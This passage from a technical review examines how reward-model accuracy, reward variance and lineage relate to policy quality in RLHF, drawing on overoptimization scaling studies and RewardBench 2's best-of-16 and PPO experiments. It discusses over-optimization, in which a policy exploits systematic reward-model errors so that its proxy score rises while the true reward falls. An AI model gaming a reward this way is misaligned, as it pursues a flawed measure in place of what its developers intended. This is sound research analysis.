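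Larger proxies trained on the same data gave better gold scores. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion parameters, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same distance. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

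The same pattern occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to policies trained with DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. The formula's prediction error was half that of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, recently studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows in proportion to:

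√(min(log M, K))

M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6, so the returns to more data diminish quickly. Raising K much beyond log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimization.

The formula fitted the smallest proxy's peaks with R² = 0.992, but a formula using log M without the square root fitted them almost as well (R² = 0.990). The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers, but didn't train any policies.

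In these experiments, a reward model that predicts the gold labels better generally gives a better result. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs hold up equally well under optimization, regardless of their size and training data. But their proxies all had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model, so they differed much less than public reward models do. Their curves also plot reward against the distance the policy has moved, so they don't show how long the policy took to move that far.

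### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues at Princeton University studied that speed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). They considered policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO. These methods repeatedly adjust the policy's weights in the direction that most increases the average reward.

Their central quantity is reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model's scores spread over the answers that a given policy produces to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers, y and y′, drawn independently from the policy:

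reward variance = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

They proved that low reward variance makes learning slow. Suppose a developer wants the average reward to rise by some fixed amount. The time this takes is at least:

C / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

The average is over the training prompts, and C depends on the size of the desired gain, the KL penalty, the length of the answers and how sensitive the policy's outputs are to its weights. If C stays the same, a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, however accurate the reward model is.

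Policy-gradient methods learn from differences between the scores of a policy's answers. If every answer the policy is likely to write gets nearly the same score, making one answer more likely than another hardly changes the average score, so the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues also showed that the gradient can't grow quickly from there. Their result gives only a lower bound on training time, so high variance in the scores doesn't guarantee fast learning.

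### A case with four answers

Suppose a policy gives four answers to a prompt, each with probability 0.25. Reward model A ranks them perfectly but gives them almost equal scores. Reward model B swaps the best two answers but scores both well above the other two.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the best answer | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| Score of the second | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Score of the third | 0.98 | 0.1 |
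| Score of the worst | 0.97 | 0.0 |
| Pairs in the right order | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance | 0.000125 | 0.205 |
| First gradient step on the best answer | 0.00375 | 0.1 |

A language model gives each option a number called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the simplest case, where each whole answer has its own logit, the gradient for an answer's logit is its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average:

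gradient = π(y) · (r(y) − average score)

With model A, the average score is 0.985, so the gradient for the best answer is 0.25 × 0.015 = 0.00375. With model B, the average score is 0.5, and the gradient is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, about 27 times as large. If the four answers are truly worth 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the true reward initially rises 36 times as fast with model B.

Model B loses its advantage with enough training and no KL penalty, because the policy settles on the second-best answer, whereas model A leads it to the best one. Model A is also better for best-of-N sampling, where only the order of the scores matters, and Razin and colleagues proved that no reward model can beat a perfectly accurate one in that setting. Accuracy therefore matters more for best-of-N sampling and long training runs, but developers usually keep policy-gradient runs short to avoid over-optimization.

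### Two consequences of the theorem

Accuracy therefore doesn't determine how well a reward model trains a policy. For any starting policy, Razin and colleagues constructed a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and a very inaccurate one that trains it quickly. The inaccurate one gives a high score to a single good answer and ranks all the others in reverse order. With 1,000 possible answers, it would rank only 0.2 percent of pairs correctly but quickly push the policy towards a good answer. The researchers stress that accurate reward models don't generally train policies poorly. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train policies quickly and others slowly.

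The second consequence is that the best reward model depends on the policy, which a leaderboard with a single ranking can't show. Suppose answers P and Q are both good, but one reward model gives a high score only to P and another only to Q. A policy that often writes P but almost never writes Q will learn quickly from the first model, while the second will give nearly all of that policy's answers the same low score. The opposite is true for a policy that often writes Q but almost never writes P.

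These proofs about which reward model trains a policy faster assume that each answer has its own logit and that the gradient is exact. In practice, a language model shares its weights across all answers, and developers estimate the gradient from samples.

### Experiments with reward models of known variance

Razin and colleagues therefore ran experiments with ordinary language models, using ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They relabelled UltraFeedback with ArmoRM and trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from Pythia 2.8B, the policy they were about to train, and answers from UltraFeedback's original models. They made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This left every ranking intact, so the sixth model was perfectly accurate, but its scores had low variance.

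They trained the policy with each reward model for six epochs using RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each sampled answer with the others for the same prompt. The last column ranks the six reward models by how much the policy's true reward rose after one epoch. This is the only order without ties that fits their published rank correlations (author's calculation).

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Rank by true reward |
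|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| ArmoRM with half its scores shrunk | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

The perfectly accurate model did worse than four models that ranked only 62 to 66 percent of the policy's answer pairs correctly. Even ArmoRM's unaltered scores, with a variance of 0.256, raised the policy's true reward more slowly than some proxies did during the first couple of epochs. With longer training, the true reward of policies trained on the proxies levelled off sooner, and in some cases it could fall.

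Of the five reward models, the one trained only on UltraFeedback's answers was the most accurate on those answers but trained the worst policy. Benchmark accuracy is also a poor guide to policy quality when the benchmark's answers differ from those the policy writes.

Among the five trained models, however, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers give the same ranking. Only the sixth model, which the researchers built for this purpose, separates the two measures. The table below gives the correlations across all six reward models for this experiment and three variations on it. The last column uses the average of variance and accuracy.

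| Policy and source of true reward | Variance and training reward | Variance and true reward | Accuracy on policy's answers and true reward | Combined measure and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, ArmoRM | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 1B, ArmoRM | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 1B first tuned on UltraFeedback, ArmoRM | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia 1B, a different reward model | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

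In most cases, variance predicted the reward used in training well, as the theorem implies. It predicted the true reward much less well, because a policy can quickly learn to get high scores from an inaccurate reward model. With six reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The correlation between variance alone and the true reward exceeded that level only in the first experiment, while the correlation for the combined measure exceeded it in the first two.

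### Does rescaling the scores solve the problem?

A low variance may only reflect the units of the scores, since multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100. Developers often rescale rewards before training, and in the four-answer case, dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation removes the problem. The first step on the best answer becomes 0.34 for model A and 0.22 for model B, so the more accurate model now trains the policy faster.

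Razin and colleagues also rescaled their reward models, but with one constant for each model. They had the policy write 10 answers to each of 500 prompts, then adjusted each reward model so that its 5,000 scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This removes differences in scale between reward models, such as the hundredfold difference between ArmoRM's and Skywork's typical score gaps. It doesn't help when a reward model separates answers well on some prompts and poorly on others. On half of the prompts, the sixth model's scores still differed a thousand times less than they otherwise would have.

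After this adjustment, reward variance is roughly the share of the total spread in a reward model's scores that lies between answers to the same prompt. ArmoRM's variance of 0.256 means about three-quarters of its spread is between prompts, where it can't help a policy choose an answer. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts, so this share can partly reflect arbitrary differences.

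The researchers also tried dividing each model's scores by their typical spread within a prompt. In the Pythia 1B experiment, the original variance measure still correlated at 0.94 with the gain in training reward, but its correlation with the gain in true reward fell from 0.41 to 0.28. Accuracy on the policy's own answers now correlated more strongly with the gain in true reward, at 0.42. With only six models, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they give little support for choosing a reward model by variance alone.

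Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO, normally goes further by dividing each prompt's scores by their standard deviation. This would restore the sixth model's shrunken scores almost exactly. Razin and colleagues used GRPO to repeat a comparison of public reward models, but not to test the sixth model, so their experiments don't show whether that model would still be at a disadvantage.

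Rescaling also amplifies noise. If all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, their scores may differ only because of small errors, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes those errors count as much as a clear preference on another prompt. Razin and colleagues note that the gradient is also estimated from a few samples. When the true gradient is small, sampling noise can dominate the estimate, and scaling up the rewards amplifies the noise along with the gradient. In preliminary experiments, they found that rescaling didn't change the overall pattern. As an alternative, they suggest training reward models to separate answers by larger margins.

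The KL penalty makes the sixth model's result harder to interpret. At the researchers' penalty strength of 0.05, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the better answer by almost 500 million when the score gap is 1, but by only 1.02 when it is 0.001. On half of the prompts, the penalty would therefore keep the policy close to its starting point however long training lasted. The sixth model's poor result probably comes partly from this change in the optimal policy, and not only from slow learning.

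### The same reward models with different policies

To test the second consequence, Razin and colleagues trained six policies with each of four public reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. The table shows the average gain in true reward over three runs, with each reward model's RewardBench score in the heading.

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | Tülu 2 8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) |
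|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model depends on the policy. The Tülu model was clearly best for Llama 3.2 1B, but GRM-Llama was best for the 3B version. Some of the other gaps, including all of those for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, are no larger than the variation between runs.

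RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score. But it was the least accurate on the policies' answers and gave the smallest true gain for four of the six policies, so high variance does not make up for low accuracy.

The table also supports RewardBench more than the researchers' argument suggests. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score gave the largest gain for four of the six policies, and the order of gains was never the reverse of the order of scores. The scores range from 65 to 91, a much wider spread than in the Berkeley experiment, which may be why RewardBench predicted the gains better here.

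All of these experiments use ArmoRM as the true reward, so they measure how quickly the policies' ArmoRM scores rise. ArmoRM has its own biases, and people might rank the policies differently. Reward variance can't explain why RewardBench failed to predict human votes in the Berkeley experiment, because DPO there used only the order of the scores.

### Reward models with deliberately wrong labels

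In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured the link between accuracy and policy quality more directly. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same data, but reversed a different share of the labels for each one. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 comparisons from ten training runs.

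For each comparison, they measured how much of the possible improvement survived when they optimized the policy with the wrong reward:

ratio = (true reward after training on the copy − starting reward) / (true reward after training on the true reward − starting reward)

Suppose the starting policy has a true reward of 2.0. Training on the true reward raises it to 3.0, and training on the copy raises it to 2.6. The ratio of the second gain to the first is 0.6, so training on the copy loses 40 percent of the possible gain.

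Accuracy on RewardBench's items correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.64 for PPO. These are fairly large correlations, although Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. In a straight-line fit, accuracy explains about 57 percent of the variation for best-of-N and 41 percent for PPO. The remaining variation still matters to a developer, because reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different policies.

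The choice of test items affected how well accuracy predicted the results. Pairs of middling and poor answers worked best for best-of-N sampling. Pairs of excellent and middling answers worked better for PPO, probably because PPO moves the policy further and its later answers are mostly good. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Calibration had almost no correlation with the results.

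Testing reward models on the policy's own answers instead of RewardBench's original answers lowered the rank correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N but raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. Razin's group found a much larger difference between the two kinds of test, perhaps because they deliberately trained reward models on different mixtures of answers, whereas all ten reward models in Wen's experiment learned from the same answers.

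Wen and colleagues also examined why equally accurate reward models differ. Suppose a reward model's score is the true score plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed. Let s be the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the reward model's scores. Then s is also the share of any apparent improvement that is real, and accuracy depends on nothing else:

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√s) / π

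At 60 percent accuracy, only about 10 percent of the apparent improvement is real. The real share rises to half at 75 percent accuracy and about 90 percent at 90 percent accuracy (author's calculations). In this simple case, developers could judge over-optimization from accuracy alone.

But Gao and colleagues prove that random noise of this kind can only slow the rise in true reward, not make it fall, so the falls they observed must have another cause. Either the noise occasionally produces enormous errors, or reward models systematically overrate certain kinds of answers, which optimization then makes more common. Two reward models with the same number of errors on a benchmark can differ in how far a policy can exploit those errors.

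Wen's results fit this explanation. When the true reward was the model trained on clean labels, stronger best-of-N optimization hardly ever lowered the true score. When it was the model trained with 15 percent of its labels reversed, the true score eventually fell for nearly every copy, including some with similar accuracy.

Reversing labels lets the researchers precisely control each reward model's quality, but it produces artificial errors. Public reward models also differ in their base models, training answers and style biases, so their accuracy might predict policy quality less well than it did for ten models that differed only in their labels. The 90 comparisons reuse the same ten models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent comparisons would.

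### When moderate accuracy seemed best

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones. They used QA-Feedback, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions that need long answers. Separate reward models scored answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers trained these models for different numbers of steps and obtained accuracies from 49 to 69 percent for relevance, 64 to 77 percent for factuality and 44 to 70 percent for completeness.

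They then used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, and stopped a run if the policy drifted too far from its starting point. For all three qualities and all three sizes, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy.

Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models cause the policy to overfit. They also found that, during training, the best reward model's scores varied more than the most accurate model's for relevance and completeness, as the Princeton theory predicts, but less for factuality. Variance therefore can't explain all three results.

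The main weakness is how they judged the policies. They used three other reward models rather than people or a much larger gold model. The three models were 69.6 percent accurate for relevance, 77.8 percent for factuality and 70.9 percent for completeness, which is hardly better than the best reward models under test. When one of them scores one policy below another, it may therefore be wrong. The experiments with a gold model don't have this problem, because the gold model's score is the true reward by definition.

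If most of the reward models had moderate accuracy, the best policy would probably come from one of them even if accuracy made no difference. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model architecture. Their result is a reason for developers to compare several reward models by training policies with them, but not a reason to prefer a less accurate one.

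## RewardBench 2: benchmark scores set against best-of-N and PPO results

AI2 had already trained policies with competing reward models before it replaced RewardBench. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two training methods and found that better reward models brought only small gains in PPO. In Malik and colleagues' summary of the finding, reward models that performed differently on accuracy benchmarks performed similarly well in PPO.

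AI2 released RewardBench 2 in June 2025, and Malik and colleagues presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, which lists it as *RewardEval*. The first RewardBench had reused prompts from tests of finished policies, so the researchers collected new ones. They also ran two experiments to check whether scores on the new benchmark predict how well reward models work in practice. One used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling, and the other used 17 to train policies with PPO.

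### Four answers and six domains

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 items. About 70 percent of the prompts are real requests people typed to chatbots, mostly from an unreleased part of the WildChat collection. The researchers checked the prompts against twenty widely used tests of language models and found no overlap in the final set. In five of the six domains, each item has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random scoring is right 25 percent of the time.

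| Domain | Items | Correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an added rule, such as "Answer without the letter u" | Break the rule |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the right result | Reach a wrong result |
| Safety | 450 | Declines an unsuitable request | Comply with it |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question |
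| Ties | 102 | Several, all equally correct | Several |

Some of the wrong answers in the Factuality domain contain mistakes that language models made on their own, and others contain subtle errors that the researchers told models to insert. Items with only natural mistakes were the hardest for reward models. Tests that rely on planted errors, as RM-Bench does for chat, may therefore make reward models look better at spotting mistakes than they are.

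GPT-4o labeled which answers were accurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four. The researchers discarded the roughly 30 percent of items where their results conflicted. But when the researchers later tested the same version of GPT-4o as a judge, it got only 56.8 percent of the Factuality items right. GPT-4o's verdicts evidently depend a lot on how the question is asked, and some of the labels may be wrong.

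Labels in two other domains are more reliable. In the instruction-following items, a program checks whether each answer obeys the added rule, and the researchers verified every mathematics item by hand. They took all four answers to each instruction-following item from the same model. Otherwise, an item might pair a good answer that breaks the rule with a poor one that obeys it, and people could reasonably disagree about which is better.

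Each Safety item in RewardBench 2 pairs one response that declines with three that comply, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would score close to 100. The first RewardBench avoided this weakness by including 250 harmless prompts.

### Scoring "Name a color of the rainbow"

This prompt, from the Ties domain, has seven correct answers and countless wrong ones. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and it should have no strong preference for red over indigo. The Ties score combines two tests:

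1. Every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.
2. The gap between the correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

Here are invented scores from three reward models. The gap in the second test is between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
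| Highest correct answer, "red" | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Lowest correct answer, "indigo" | 4.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Highest wrong answer, "brown" | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Spread among correct answers | 0.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Gap between correct and wrong | 3.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| First test | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Second test | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Models A and B have the same ordinary accuracy, since both rank all seven colours above "brown". But model B's scores differ more between two correct answers, "red" and "indigo", than between "indigo" and the incorrect answer, "brown". By the Bradley-Terry formula, its scores mean that people would prefer "red" to "indigo" 88 percent of the time and "indigo" to "brown" only 62 percent of the time.

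Multiplying all of a model's scores by the same number doesn't change either result, so the Ties score allows a fair comparison between reward models with different scales. A policy trained on a reward model that passes both tests may still lack variety, because training with a weak KL penalty would magnify even model A's small preference for "red".

### Scores at release and since

The overall score is the plain average of the six domains. These are some of the results at release, including one of the reward models that AI2 trained for the project:

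| Model | Average | Factuality | Instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 77.2 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 81.1 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| QRM 27B (Gemma 2) | 76.7 | 78.5 | 37.2 | 69.9 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 83.2 |
| INF-ORM-70B | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| AI2's 70B reward model | 76.1 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 |
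| Skywork-Reward 27B | 75.8 | 73.7 | 40.3 | 70.5 | 94.2 | 93.2 | 82.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (judge) | 75.4 | 73.3 | 54.4 | 75.0 | 90.3 | 92.1 | 67.2 |
| ArmoRM | 66.5 | 65.7 | 41.9 | 66.1 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 66.3 |

Precise instruction following is the hardest domain. The best dedicated reward model in the published table got 45.0 percent of these items right, while the two language models used as judges in the table above got about 55 percent. Dedicated reward models did best on Safety and Focus.

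Scores on RewardBench 2 are about 20 points lower than on the first benchmark. Skywork's 27B model, for example, fell from 93.8 to 75.8. Part of the drop comes from having three wrong answers per item instead of one. If a model beats each wrong answer 93.8 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it beats all three 82.5 percent of the time. If its errors all come from guessing on the same few items, it would score about 91 percent. The new format therefore explains between 3 and 11 of the 18 points, and harder items explain the rest.

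Scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' models than for AI2's own. Malik and colleagues take this as a possible sign that developers had been tuning their models to the first benchmark.

Skywork's training data overlapped with RewardBench, and RewardBench 2's new prompts allow another check on the effect of that overlap. After Skywork removed the overlapping pairs, its two models scored slightly higher on RewardBench. On the new prompts, the versions trained on the cleaned data score slightly lower than the originals, 71.7 against 73.1 for the 8B model and 75.3 against 75.8 for the 27B model. These differences are too small to mean much, since sampling error alone is about one point on the overall average (author's calculation). The order of the leading models at release is uncertain for the same reason.

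Scores on RewardBench 2 have since risen. Malik and colleagues list a best score of 84.1 in the 2026 version of their paper. *VERA* (2026), a study of language models as judges, cites published scores of 79.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 77.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A Stanford database has results for 188 models on the benchmark and lists it as not yet saturated.

Averages in later papers are not always comparable with the leaderboard's. The Ties score needs a number for every answer, which researchers don't have if they only ask a judge to pick the best one. *VERA* replaces the Ties score with a simple choice, while *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of written guidelines for judges, omits the Ties domain. Without Ties, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have had the highest average at release, 77.0, instead of the seventh highest (author's calculation).

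The average can also hide a large drop in one domain. In the *VERA* experiments, further training of an 8-billion-parameter judge lowered its Safety accuracy from 81.4 to 50.4 percent, but its overall average fell only from 66.9 to 65.2 because it improved in other domains. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, Safety accuracy fell by 24 points while the average rose slightly.

### What AI2 learned from training 120 reward models

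Public reward models differ in so many ways that it's hard to say why one beats another. Malik and colleagues therefore trained 120 reward models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, varying the base model, the preference data, the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the data).

They used two sets of preference data. The Tülu set has about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork set has the 80,000 pairs described earlier. The table gives the best average score for each combination. SFT (supervised fine-tuning) is the first stage of AI2's Tülu 3 training, in which the model imitates example answers. The DPO and RL versions come from later stages of that training.

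| Base model | Tülu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B RL | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |

Combining the Tülu and Skywork data helped every base model, because each set is strong in different domains. With Tülu 3 8B SFT as the base model, the Tülu data gave 74.3 percent on Factuality and the Skywork data 62.9. On Focus, the Skywork data gave 93.7 percent and the Tülu data 71.3. Using only part of either set made the results worse.

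Most of Qwen's large gain came from Ties, a category that has only 102 items but counts for a sixth of the average. Adding the Tülu data to the Skywork data raised Qwen's Ties score from 56.0 to 87.6, which accounts for 5.3 of the 8.8 points it gained overall.

The reward model's score also depended on its base model and on how that model had been trained after pretraining. All three Tülu models and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were trained from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B. With the combined data, a reward model built directly on Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, compared with 68.2 to 68.7 for those built on the Tülu models and 72.8 for the one built on Llama Instruct. Reward models built on the later Tülu versions did slightly better on Factuality and slightly worse on Safety than the one built on the SFT version, which matches the strengths of the language models themselves.

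Qwen-based reward models did especially well in mathematics, like the Qwen models they were built on. Malik and colleagues point out that the best of them, at 71.6 percent, scored higher than their 70-billion-parameter reward models. But it beat the better of those by only three items.

The researchers also questioned the usual practice of training a reward model for only one epoch to avoid overfitting. A second epoch raised the score by between 0.3 and 3.5 points in four of the five settings, and a third never gave a useful further gain. In the fifth setting, which had the highest learning rate, each extra epoch lowered the score, from 55.6 to 52.9 and then 49.8. These comparisons don't have error bars, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

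Another test used 977 prompts with answers from eight language models. Reward models tended to rank their own base model's answers higher than other reward models did. The preference was slight but statistically significant, and it remained among reward models trained on the same data. A benchmark whose answers all came from one model family would therefore favour reward models from that family, so the researchers drew RewardBench 2's answers from 20 models.

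### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

In the first of the two experiments, the researchers used Tülu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests covering mathematics, programming, instruction following, reasoning, factual knowledge and general chat. For each of the 113 reward models, they took the answer it rated highest for each prompt and graded these answers as if they were the policy's only ones.

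The average result had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. Factuality was the most predictive domain. Scores on the mathematics items predicted results on mathematics and programming tests especially well, which suggests that scores on individual domains are useful to developers. Scores on Focus and Ties were less predictive, perhaps because none of the seven tests measures those skills.

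This correlation covers 113 models, so it is far less likely to be due to chance than the Berkeley group's 0.77, which covers nine. But its size depends on the range of models tested. Across the 17 reward models in the PPO experiment, the correlation between the published benchmark and PPO scores is 0.91. It falls to 0.65 without the three models that the researchers deliberately made bad by training them on data with flipped labels (author's calculations). For a developer choosing among decent reward models, the correlation is likely to be closer to 0.65.

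The correlation also depends on the policy. Malik and colleagues tried stronger policies, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Most of the 16 answers from these policies were so often correct that choosing among them made little difference, and results on the seven tests stopped correlating even with one another. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies to a fairly weak policy, where a reward model can help most.

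### PPO with 17 reward models

In the second experiment, the researchers used PPO to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with each of 17 reward models. They took the training prompts from the Tülu preference data and measured each policy's average score on nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1. AI2's DPO version, trained on the same preference data, scored 60.3.

| Reward model's base | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
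|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B RL | Both | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Both | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, high learning rate | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, high learning rate, three epochs | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, flipped labels | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, flipped labels | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
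| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

Nine of the reward models, including those in the first five rows, were built on a Tülu model and trained on data that included the Tülu prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, about the same as the DPO version. The reward model with the highest benchmark score produced a slightly worse policy than one that scored 13 points lower.

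Chance could explain the order of the nine, so it doesn't show that the less accurate reward models were better. The nine span only 1.2 points, and two pairs of reward models with the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs led to policies that differ by 0.8 and 1.3 points. The results do suggest that, in this setup, raising a reward model's score from 50 to 68 brought no measurable gain in PPO, as in the earlier comparison by Ivison and colleagues.

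The benchmark did identify the bad reward models. The worst one, which scored 6.1, ranks answers almost backwards, and training with it lowered the policy's score by 16 points. Training with the one that scored 22.1 left the policy's score unchanged.

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and made the best choices in best-of-16 sampling, yet the policies trained on them with PPO scored only 54.5 to 56.4, little better than the starting policy. A reward model with partly corrupted labels and a benchmark score of 41.4 produced a policy that did at least as well. Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage, meaning the base model and training stages behind a model. They advise developers to build the reward model on a model of the same lineage as the policy.

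The cleanest evidence comes from comparing rows two and nine, whose reward models were trained on the same data at the same learning rate for one epoch and differ only in their base model. The Llama-based one scored 4.6 points higher on the benchmark, but its policy scored 5.9 points lower.

A mismatch in prompts had a smaller effect. The two reward models trained only on Skywork's data matched the policy's lineage, but their training data lacked the kinds of prompts that PPO used. Their policies scored 57.0 and 58.5, better than the starting policy but worse than the nine policies trained with matched reward models.

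Because the mismatched reward models score high on the benchmark, they can reverse its relationship with PPO results. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between the two is 0.72. Without the three that had flipped labels, it is −0.72. The researchers also published scores on older benchmarks for the same reward models, so the remaining 14 allow a comparison (author's calculations):

| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
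|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.43 | −0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 | −0.72 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.88 | −0.29 |

RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-16 results better than its predecessor but not as well as the other three. PPE's checkable questions, unlike its human votes, have an advantage because they share two sources, MATH and IFEval, with the best-of-16 tests. The 14 reward models, built from a few combinations of base model and data, are too few to rank the benchmarks with confidence. The negative correlations with PPO come mostly from the five mismatched reward models and would disappear in a sample without them.

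### Why might lineage matter?

Malik and colleagues show the effect but don't establish its cause. The Llama-based reward models can clearly judge the starting policy's answers, since they did best on the best-of-16 test, which used answers from that same policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT. The problem in PPO must come from something PPO uses and best-of-16 doesn't, such as the size of the score gaps, or from the new kinds of answers the policy writes as it changes. One possible cause is low reward variance on the policy's answers.

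The strength of the KL penalty could also explain the gap, since its effect depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. The researchers repeated the PPO runs for the mismatched reward models with β = 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap remained. This makes a poorly chosen β a less likely explanation, but two nearby values can't rule it out because reward models' scales differ so much.

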